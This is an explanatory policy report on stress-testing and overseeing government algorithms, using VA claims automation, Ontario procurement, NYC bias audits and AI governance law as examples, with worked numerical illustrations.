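We cannot infer from these four cases how often public systems fail or which faults are most common. Investigators pick systems that already look suspicious, and three of these cases became public because someone with legal powers investigated. The Inspectorate identified seven algorithms at the probation service and examined the four it considered riskiest. One of those four algorithms had faulty code, but that rate cannot be generalized to all government algorithms.

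Investigators also find the faults that are easiest to prove. OxRec has a published formula and 13 questions, so an outsider could recalculate every possible score. They could not do that for a language model that summarises case files, because finding an omission requires rereading the original file. A shortage of investigations into such tools may therefore reflect the difficulty of the work more than the safety of the tools.

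For a similar reason, the average detection delay calculated from known faults is too short. Suppose ten faults began in 2018. Investigators found four after one year and two after seven, but by 2026 they still had not found the other four. The average delay for the six known faults is three years. If investigators found the remaining four in 2026, the average for all ten would be five years.

Nobody writes a public report when a tester catches a swapped formula before launch, so inquiries cover only the occasions when testing failed and leave out the checks that worked. Agencies can partly correct this by recording near misses, including who caught each one and how.

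An inspectorate could also examine a few randomly chosen systems each year, including some that nobody has complained about, for the same reason as investigating a random sample of the welfare applications that a model did not flag. If inspectors checked the arithmetic of 30 randomly chosen tools and found faults in three, the true share of faulty tools could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. That range is wide, but inquiries into known scandals can't be used to estimate the share at all, however many are held.

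## Measuring whether oversight, appeal and shutdown work under load

Robodebt had an appeal process, and Dutch probation officers were free to depart from OxRec's score, but the faults in both systems lasted for years. The existence of a governance mechanism is only the first of three levels of evidence that it works. The second is that people use it, and the third is that it changes what happens to the people affected, even when the office is busy or short of staff.

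### On paper, in use and under stress

Two reviews of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) show how much these levels can differ. VA pays disability compensation to veterans and death benefits to their survivors, and its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) audits both.

VA staff who rate disabilities use a rule engine whose warnings they can override. The software records each override, requires a reason and includes two tools for reviewing overrides. But VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) found that nobody was reviewing them regularly. VA gave its quality teams this duty in 2018 and removed it in 2020. Some staff did not know the tools existed, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*, a news account of the review. Staff made an estimated 26,600 overrides of two types in six months, and about 37% of these were unwarranted or badly justified.

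VA grants some death benefits automatically, with no human involvement, and staff monitored these decisions using a checklist. Even so, VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automatic grants in one year had a legal or procedural flaw. The evidence supported most of the grants, and the most common flaws were in how VA explained them to survivors, although at least 190 led to improper payments. The checklist covered whether the automation had worked as designed and reached the right result, but left out much of what the law requires in a decision letter, so more checks of the same kind would not have found what was missing from the letters.

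The table gives one measure of each level for four mechanisms. The time limits are invented.

| Mechanism | On paper | In use | Under stress | How to game the stress measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Every indicator has an alarm level and an owner | Alarms investigated per month | Days until staff recognise a fault that testers planted in a busy week | Warn staff about the test |
| Appeal | Applicants have a right to appeal | Appeals decided per month | Share of all wrongly refused people who have their money within 60 days | Count only the people who appealed |
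| Shutdown | A named person may stop the system | Switch-offs per year | Hours from recognising a fault to the last faulty decision, with the usual manager away | Stop the clock when someone gives the order |
| Repair | A written procedure for finding the people affected | Cases reopened | Share of affected people whose decisions and payments are right three months later | Leave out people who do not reply to letters |

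The measures in the first two columns are even easier to game. An agency can satisfy those in the first column by writing a document, and can improve those in the second by investigating trivial alarms, rejecting appeals in bulk, switching the system off when demand is low and reopening only the easiest cases.

An agency can also change the rule that defines an error. At least 7,900 of VA's automatic grants lacked the long explanation that its manual required. VA removed that requirement in March 2025, after VA OIG presented its findings that month. This may have been sensible, since the inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough. But the number of recorded violations would have fallen immediately without any survivor getting a better letter. The inspectors found similar errors in 20 decisions from that autumn.

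A mechanism can also score well on measures of use while helping few people. Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 claims, and an independent check of 500 of them, chosen at random, finds 50 wrongful refusals. Of the 50 people affected, 12 appealed and 9 won. The appeal process corrected 75% of the wrongful refusals that reached it, but only 18% of all those in the sample. The agency can calculate how often appeals succeed from its own records, but to estimate the share of all wrongful refusals that are corrected, someone has to check refusals that nobody contested.

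### How many people a fault reaches

A simple formula combines monitoring and shutdown:

wrongful decisions before the stop = extra errors per month × (detection delay + time to stop)

Extra errors are those the faulty system makes beyond what the fallback would make. If the system makes 700 errors a month and staff working by hand would make 100, the fault causes 600 extra errors a month. If it takes two months to detect the fault and another half month to stop the system, the total is 600 × 2.5 = 1,500 extra wrongful decisions.

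Detecting this fault in one month instead of two would save 600 people from a wrongful decision, while halving the time taken to stop it would save 150. If a surge triples the number of claims and the error rate stays the same, the total rises to 4,500. Busy staff would probably also notice the fault later, which would raise the total further.

The formula also assumes that errors arrive at a constant rate. At HMRC, the number of new enquiries was still rising when the problem came to light. If the fault causes 600 extra errors in the first month, 1,200 in the second and 900 in the next half-month, the total is 2,700.

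An agency can use the formula to set a pass mark. If it will accept at most 300 wrongful decisions from such a fault, it has half a month to detect the fault and stop the system. A plan to review the error figures once a month would not meet that limit, and the agency can tell this without running a test.

To measure the two times, a tester plants a fault in a copy of the system during a functional exercise and records when the fault starts, when someone able to act recognises it, and when the last faulty decision takes effect. That last decision may take effect well after the order to stop, because letters already posted and payments already queued can still do harm.

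The formula counts people but not how long they wait for a correction. If the 1,500 errors are spread evenly over the two and a half months, each person has waited an average of 1.25 months when the system stops. If repair takes another four months, the total wait is 1,875 person-months before the stop and 6,000 after it. About three quarters of the waiting therefore comes after the agency says it has dealt with the problem.

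### An appeals office after a fault

Appeals can repair some of this harm, but a fault also creates a backlog of appeals. Suppose an office can decide 250 appeals a month and normally receives 200. A fault raises the number received to 380 for three months, so the backlog grows by 130 a month and reaches 390. When the load returns to normal, the office can reduce the backlog by only 50 a month, so it needs about eight months to catch up. If illness cuts capacity to 220 during the surge and afterwards, the backlog reaches 480 and takes two years to clear.

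If staff take the oldest appeal first, the wait reaches about 47 days at the end of the third month (390 / 250 = 1.56 months) but averages about 22 days over the whole year. The pass mark should therefore limit the longest wait, as it should after an outage.

Grouping similar appeals can help more than hiring. If the office notices that the extra appeals share a cause and decides half of them as a single question, the monthly load during the fault falls from 380 to 290. The backlog then peaks at 120 and clears in less than two and a half months. Grouping requires someone to compare appeals, which could also reveal the fault.

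Even a fast appeals office helps only people who appeal. If the 180 extra appeals a month came from a fault that caused wrong decisions about 600 people a month, 70% of those people did not appeal. The agency would have to find them in its own records and correct the decisions about them.

Dividing an appeal into stages can also make waits look shorter than they are. A veteran who disagrees with VA's decision can ask for a "higher-level review" by a more senior employee. If the reviewer finds that VA failed to gather necessary evidence, VA closes the review and opens a new claim to gather it. VA OIG notes that VA reports the two stages separately, each with its own target of 125 days on average. A veteran could therefore wait 240 days and be counted as two cases within the target. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 VA completed 97.8%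 of reviews within 125 days, compared with 69.7% of claims in the category that includes these follow-ups. Hennings, a lawyer who represents veterans, supports VA OIG's recommendation that VA publish the combined wait.

### Five universities' policies under test

Evidence at the first level is the easiest to collect, and a tester can ask for more than a list of documents. *Stress-testing university AI governance* tested 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, giving 75 university-scenario pairs. The scenarios covered five kinds of activity, each at three levels of AI autonomy. The example below uses a student's assessed work as the activity.

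| What the AI does | Example | Encounters with a governed pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a person | Helps to draft an assignment | 16 of 25 |
| Does a delegated task | Produces the assignment | 4 of 25 |
| Acts on its own | Completes a semester's assessments | 0 of 25 |

A pathway counts as governed if the documents settle the case or name someone who can settle it using stated criteria and a reviewable procedure, even if the answer is no. The other 55 encounters had no determinate response.

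The researcher scored each encounter from 0 to 3 on six points: whether the documents recognise the situation, give someone authority to decide, agree with one another, set out a procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for revision. The study's rules forbid averaging these scores because a high score on one point cannot make up for a low score on another. For example, a hypothetical policy that scored 3 on five points and 1 on authority would average 2.7 out of 3, but a student with a problem would still not know who could decide it or on what basis. The rules classify that encounter as indeterminate.

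Authority was the usual weakness. In 50 of the 55 failures, the documents named a responsible role but gave too few criteria or no adequate process for deciding. The remaining five were near misses. No encounter involved a direct contradiction between documents, so a university that checked its policies only for consistency would have found nothing wrong.

One person assigned all 450 of the study's scores, and nobody checked whether a second coder would agree. Thirty encounters failed on authority alone, so a coder who scored authority slightly more generously might have passed some of them. The study also covered only public documents, and a university may have internal procedures or sensible staff who would improvise a good answer.

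The fall to zero is also less surprising than it looks, because universities wrote many of these policies about students using AI for assignments. Few of them are likely to cover an AI representing a student in an appeal, which is one of the most autonomous scenarios. The study describes these scenarios as stress conditions, not predictions.

Passing this test would prove little about what staff would do, but a failure is still a useful warning. A benefits office could apply the method to its shutdown rule in an afternoon. A rule such as "The head of digital services is responsible for the tool" names a role but leaves out what evidence justifies stopping the tool, who can stop it at 3 a.m., and who reviews the decision. The office could ask the same questions about a tool that suggests decisions, one that decides routine claims, and one that handles a claim from application to decision letter.

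### Why veterans' recorded errors rose

At the third level, an agency needs data on outcomes, but these data can mislead even when every number is correct. VA has a legal duty to help veterans gather evidence, and it counts a failure to make a reasonable effort as an error. Examples include failing to obtain medical records or to request a necessary examination.

In December 2021, VA introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects a veteran's records, summarises them for the employee who decides the claim, and orders an examination if the evidence seems insufficient. VA recorded just over 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal year 2021, the last fiscal year before the tool, and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, according to an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by the Utah news site KSL. A lawyer told The Beam there was "no doubt"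 that the tool contributed. VA said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors and attributed the rise to the number of appeals.

VA records these errors only when a veteran contests a decision, so the total depends on how many claims VA decides, how often it makes mistakes, how many veterans ask for a review and how strict the reviewers are. If a hypothetical agency gets 10% of a million decisions wrong and one in ten of the people affected appeals, it records 10,000 errors. If a few years later it gets 8% of 1.5 million decisions wrong and three in ten of those affected appeal, it records 36,000, more than three times as many, even though its error rate has fallen.

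VA's workload grew substantially. It processed 2.5 million claims in fiscal year 2024 (Military Times, *VA staff finished 2M disability claims faster than ever this year*, 2025) and 3,111,399 in 2026 (Keller, *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*, 2026). New submissions in 2026 were 80% above their 2022 level, according to VA figures (Keller, *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*, 2026). Higher-level reviews rose even faster, from 115,835 in 2021 to 283,975 in 2025 (Hennings).

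We can roughly test VA's explanation using the number of reviews, although some errors are found in appeals to a separate board instead. If errors had risen only in proportion to reviews, VA would have recorded about 162,000 in 2025. Reviews alone would explain the 329,000 errors of 2026 only if there had been about 577,000 reviews that year, twice as many as the year before. Volume therefore probably explains a large part of the increase, but not all of it. The share of reviewed decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from about 23% to 35%. VA's spokesperson did not address this trend when The Beam presented it to him.

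A rising share still does not show that the tool is to blame. Veterans with strong cases may have become more likely to ask for a review, or reviewers may have become stricter. Several other things also changed during the same years:

- **The law.** The PACT Act of 2022 made millions of veterans exposed to toxic substances eligible for benefits. It also complicated decisions about when payments should start, as Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress on behalf of its audit body, the Government Accountability Office.
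- **Examinations and training.** Thomas also described gaps in VA's oversight of medical examinations by contractors and in its management of staff training.
- **Staff.** VA added 7,300 claims processors to prepare for the PACT Act and has lost 2,400 since January 2025, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. Both inexperienced and overstretched staff may make more mistakes.
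- **Denials.** NOTUS obtained internal data showing that VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026. More denials mean more people with a reason to ask for a review, even if every denial is correct.

Recorded errors increased every year after 2021, so the staff losses and stronger push for speed since 2025 cannot explain the whole rise.

The tool can leave out evidence. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* reviewed the early version, which dealt with high blood pressure, and reported that its summaries lacked comprehensive blood pressure readings and that some decisions were inaccurate. In a 2025 case that The Beam found, an appeals judge noted "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's actual records. VA's claim that there is no evidence therefore goes too far. But these findings do not show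 how many of the roughly 263,000 additional errors came from the tool, so "no doubt" also goes too far if it implies a large share.

### Accuracy figures that rose at the same time

VA also points to its accuracy rate, which it measures on a sample of claims whether or not anyone appeals, avoiding the main weakness of the error count. In April 2026 the rate was over 94%, VA's highest in two years, but a congressman noted that VA also reported a figure of 83.31%, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The first figure is the share of individual issues, such as a bad knee or hearing loss, that VA decided correctly, and the second is the share of claims with no errors.

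The two figures are compatible. If a claim has three issues and VA decides each one correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole claim right 83% of the time (0.94³). VA says the issue-level figure shows more precisely where the problems are, which is a good reason for managers to use it. Veterans who want to know their chance of getting a decision without mistakes need the claim-level figure, which has also improved, from about 79% in 2024, according to NOTUS.

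Both figures depend on what the checkers count as an error. An official at the inspector general's office told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist internally, and that her office finds a higher error rate because it looks for any departure from law or policy.

In a separate review of decisions about painful scars, the inspectors estimated that 17,900 of 47,300 decisions, or 38%, contained at least one error. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) quotes VA's reply that only seven of the 130 decisions examined, or 5.4%, had led to improper payments. Either figure can be useful if the reader knows that the first covers decisions with any error and the second only those with errors that affected payments.

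VA also gave a third figure, 0.015%, which has no such justification. VA divided the seven improper payments by all 47,300 decisions, although the inspectors had checked only some of them.

### A comparison that would settle it

Comparing the claims the tool handles with all other claims would be misleading because VA selects which ones go to the tool. The criteria listed in slides published by SOCOM, the US Special Operations Command, include that the veteran's military medical records are already in the file and that VA has not previously denied a claim for the same condition. Such claims are probably easier than average, so the tool could look good even if it made decisions on them worse. The comparison would also be unfair if VA checked automated claims against a shorter list, as it did with death benefits.

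VA could settle the question with a trial that randomly assigns either the tool or an employee to gather the evidence for each claim that meets the tool's conditions. Experienced reviewers would then apply the same full checklist to a random sample of files from both groups, including those of veterans who never appealed. Someone would first have to remove the tool's summaries so that the reviewers would not know which files it had handled.

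If employees missed necessary evidence in 10% of claims, VA would need about 700 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 files from each. Finding enough claims would be easy, since the tool was contributing to 50,000 decisions a month by April 2026, but reviewing the files would take a lot of skilled labour. The trial should include offices on mandatory overtime and offices with a normal workload, because gaps in a summary may do much more harm when staff have a quota to meet than when they have time to read the original records.

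VA could also use old claims to estimate the tool's effect on errors, because it introduced the tool gradually. According to WSAW's *Modernized VA benefit claims processing system impacting veterans* (2023), VA started with high blood pressure claims at one office in Boise and was using the tool at ten sites by October 2023. Reviewers could compare old files from offices that had the tool with files from offices that did not yet have it. If the error rate in claims for the same condition rose from 10% to 16% at offices with the tool and from 10% to 13% at the others, the tool would be a plausible cause of three of the six percentage points. Changes that affected all offices would account for the other three.

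This second method is weaker because VA did not choose the offices at random. MeriTalk's *VA Credits Automation for Faster Claims Processing* (2026) mentions that VA also distributes work through a national queue, so reviewers would need to establish which office handled each claim. But the old files already exist, whereas the chance to run a trial may not last, because VA plans to use the tool on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

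## Deciding who runs the tests and what follows from a failed one

VA has the files and staff to run a trial of its claims tool, but it plans to use the tool on nearly every claim, so its managers have a reason to hope for a good result. VA's inspector general has no stake in those plans but can only recommend changes.

### Four possible testers

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to compel change |
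|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model, but few of the agency's cases or staff | Low, since a failure could cost it the sale | Strong on software, weak on casework | Can change the product |
| Agency | Its own cases and staff, but often not the code | Limited, since its managers chose the system | Depends on whom it employs | Can stop using the system |
| Inspectorate or auditor | Whatever the law lets it demand | High | Strong on procedure, often weaker on software | Usually recommends, sometimes orders |
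| Outside researchers | Whatever others publish or share | High, unless the supplier pays them | Strong within their specialism | Only publicity |

Suppliers usually run the first tests because they have the model. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province relied too much on suppliers. Ontario bought a facial recognition service to check people's identity before they register for online services. The supplier had tested it on 214 people and acknowledged in its own report that this was too few. A second test, of whether the system could detect a fake face, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry challenged neither report.

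If a minority made up 5% of the 214 people tested, the test included about 11 of its members. Even if the system recognised all 11, it could fail for up to 24% of that group, at 95% confidence. The ministry says it has since introduced the service in phases with more diverse testing, and that people can use government services in person. The auditors have not yet verified this.

An agency can test a product on its own cases if it still employs people who know how to. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lost 63 people who had worked on AI in its research unit, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. Another AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025, and the IRS paused or suspended that team's support for 10 of 11 projects.

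Inspectors can sometimes demand evidence that nobody else can get, such as the code for OxRec, but they first need to know which systems exist. The US Small Business Administration published its first list of AI uses in March 2026. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* explains that the agency had used machine learning since at least 2021 and that a 2022 law required a public list every year.

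Outside researchers rarely get the kind of access that Amsterdam gave journalists to Smart Check. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months to find 116 of these audits. They knew of no public collection, and some new audits had replaced old ones at the same web address.

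A public body can combine these testers. The supplier tests the model, the agency repeats the tests with its own cases and staff, and an auditor adds some cases that neither has seen. Researchers can then check the published results.

### What bank stress tests add

In a typical bank stress test, a supervisor such as the US Federal Reserve tests every large bank against the same hypothetical recession. The supervisor estimates how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, each bank would have left, and publishes the results. A bank that would have too little left may have to hold more capital or pay its shareholders less.

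A shared scenario can expose problems that separate tests miss. Suppose five councils each plan to get through a long software outage by hiring the same 20 temporary caseworkers, and each needs all 20. Every council would pass its own test, but if all five lost the same supplier's software on the same day, at least four of the plans would fail.

Welfare offices have no capital, but spare capacity serves a similar purpose. After a failed test, a supervisor could require an office to arrange overtime in advance, which halved the recovery time in the backlog example.

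Bank stress tests have failed too. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow enough short-term money. Banks that can predict a test's scenario may also prepare for little else. Van Loo cites the law professor Kathryn Judge, who argues that stress tests become more important during a crisis, but only if supervisors adapt the scenarios to that crisis.

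Van Loo also points out that these tests cover the banks, not their supervisors. A government that copies the idea therefore has to decide who will test the agency. An audit office could do it if the law let it choose the scenario and publish the result.

### The British dispute over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran cyber or market stress tests specifically for AI. It asked both to start, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The FCA and the PRA had told the committee that existing rules gave consumers and the financial system enough protection.

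The Bank replied in April that it was not taking a "wait and see" approach. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks. The simulations concern herding, in which AI trading agents react to a shock in the same way and deepen a fall in prices.

The reply only partly meets the committee's request. A simulation of trading agents can show how a market might behave, but a test modelled on those for banks would put every firm through the same AI failure and show which ones cope. Regulation Tomorrow summarises the Bank as "pursuing work on simulation methods" with other countries' authorities, which sounds like early-stage work. Waiting may have been reasonable, since the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had judged on 1 April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that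 threatened the whole system, though it also warned that the risk could rise rapidly.

The Bank does not appear to have published any results as of early October 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the simulations are a good substitute for the tests the committee wanted.

The committee also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them under financial regulators' supervision. This could help with access, because a single bank has little power to make a large supplier take part in a test. The Treasury expects to make its first decisions this year but will not say which companies it is considering.

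### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many that help officials decide on benefits or asylum. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. For most uses by public bodies, the supplier will assess its own compliance.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21, already applies to US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, which according to the National Law Review include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring,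 human oversight and appeals. Agencies must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs inadequately until it complies, and must stop using it altogether if they cannot properly reduce the risks.

Few of these duties amount to a stress test:

| Provision | What it requires | Testing under disruption? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance | Not explicitly |
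| AI Act, Article 15 | A system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings | Implied for the system, but not for the agency's staff |
| AI Act, Article 27 | A public body's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | No, only documentation |
| OMB memorandum, testing | Tests before deployment | Not explicitly |
| OMB memorandum, impact assessment | A record of the system's purpose, data quality and possible effects | No, only documentation |

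An agency could therefore comply with all five without finding out whether its staff can cope with a surge or an outage. Other industries have stricter rules. Van Loo cites a federal rule requiring major American airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least every three years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, nuclear regulators around the world made plant operators simulate similar breakdowns.

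Both the AI Act and the memorandum would probably also exclude rule engines, although these can stop someone's benefits just as quickly.

### Whether required checks get done

When the American deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, including the VA, NASA and the Labor Department. Others had reclassified uses of AI or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but it is also an easy way to avoid the minimum practices, which apply only to high-impact uses.

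In September the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed records for five high-impact systems that help the IRS select work, such as which tax returns to examine. ExecutiveGov, a government news site, reports that two had no impact assessment, and the other three had assessments done under older guidance. Only one had records of data-quality tests.

IRS staff said they had checked the data for all five systems. That may be true, and FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers had simply not made documentation a priority. But without records, nobody can repeat the checks or see what they covered. The missing records matter more because the systems draw on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the original sources for operational decisions. The IRS promised to finish the impact assessments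 by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Ontario did test a group of products but gave the results little weight. Its procurement agency wanted to approve suppliers of AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. It sent each supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario found these errors among the 20 suppliers that the agency approved:

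- 12 recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor had prescribed;
- 9 made things up, such as a referral that nobody had mentioned;
- 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. Suppliers needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any criterion. A supplier could have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls, which together counted for 93 points, and still passed with up to 437. Adding up the scores hid failures, much as averaging did for the invented housing tool. A better rule would have set a separate pass mark for dangerous errors, such as naming the wrong drug.

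The agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Agency staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

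A bias audit can comply with the rules and still give a misleading result because of missing data. These audits compare the rates at which groups advance. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84, above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. But if another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none advanced, the true ratio is 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data like these could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

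Like the inquiries into known failures, these audits cannot show how common such lapses are, and the IRS review covered only five systems. But the New York comparison suggests that an agency's own report of few problems is weak evidence that few exist, unless someone rechecks a sample.

### After a failed test

Local Law 144 sets no ratio that a tool must reach. An employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the software, at least as far as this law is concerned. To avoid that, a public body should decide what will follow a failure when it sets the pass mark. These rules are for an invented benefits tool:

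| Result | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails only for people in shared housing | **Restrict:** staff decide those cases without it | The same day |
| The cause is known and the supplier can correct it | **Repair:** the tool stays restricted in the meantime | 30 days |
| The supplier delivers a repair | **Retest:** staff rerun the old cases and add new ones | 10 working days |
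| The retest fails, or nobody can find the cause | **Withdraw:** staff use the fallback for every case | The next working day |

A named person, such as the head of benefits, should make each decision, and a deputy should cover holidays. If nobody decides by the deadline, the stricter option should take effect automatically, as ICCAT's default cut to the tuna quota does.

Retests also need a limit. If an inadequate tool has a 10% chance of passing by luck, five attempts with fresh cases give it a 41% chance of passing at least once. The team should therefore report every attempt. Ontario's auditors raised a similar concern about the scribes, because suppliers produced the notes unobserved and could have processed the recordings repeatedly.

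The OMB memorandum tells each agency to appoint a chief AI officer to promote its AI goals. At the National Archives, this officer can also waive the minimum practices, though only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review. Someone whose job is to promote AI may be too willing to excuse a failed test. Requiring a second signature from the official responsible for the affected service would be safer. Agencies must also disclose their waivers publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. This makes careless waivers riskier for whoever signs them.

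### Whether to publish the results

Publishing test results has the same advantages as publishing the report of an exercise, and it also gives people grounds to question decisions made about them. Without published results, legislators and the public have to take an agency's word that it is prepared.

Agencies have good reasons to be cautious about publishing test results. Fraudsters can learn from a detailed report which false answers get past a check. Bad results can also frighten people away from a service that is still better than the alternative. And if managers expect embarrassing headlines, they may choose easier scenarios, so the published results look better but the agency learns less.

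An agency can handle most of these problems by delaying the release of some details rather than keeping the whole result secret. It can publish the pass mark before the test, and the result, the decision and the repair deadline soon afterwards. It can give the exploitable details to its auditor immediately and to the public once the repair has passed a retest, or on a fixed date if the repair is late. An outside body should choose the scenario, so that managers cannot protect their reputation by picking an easy one. The agency should keep every old report online, because a reader who sees only the latest pass cannot tell how many failures came before it.
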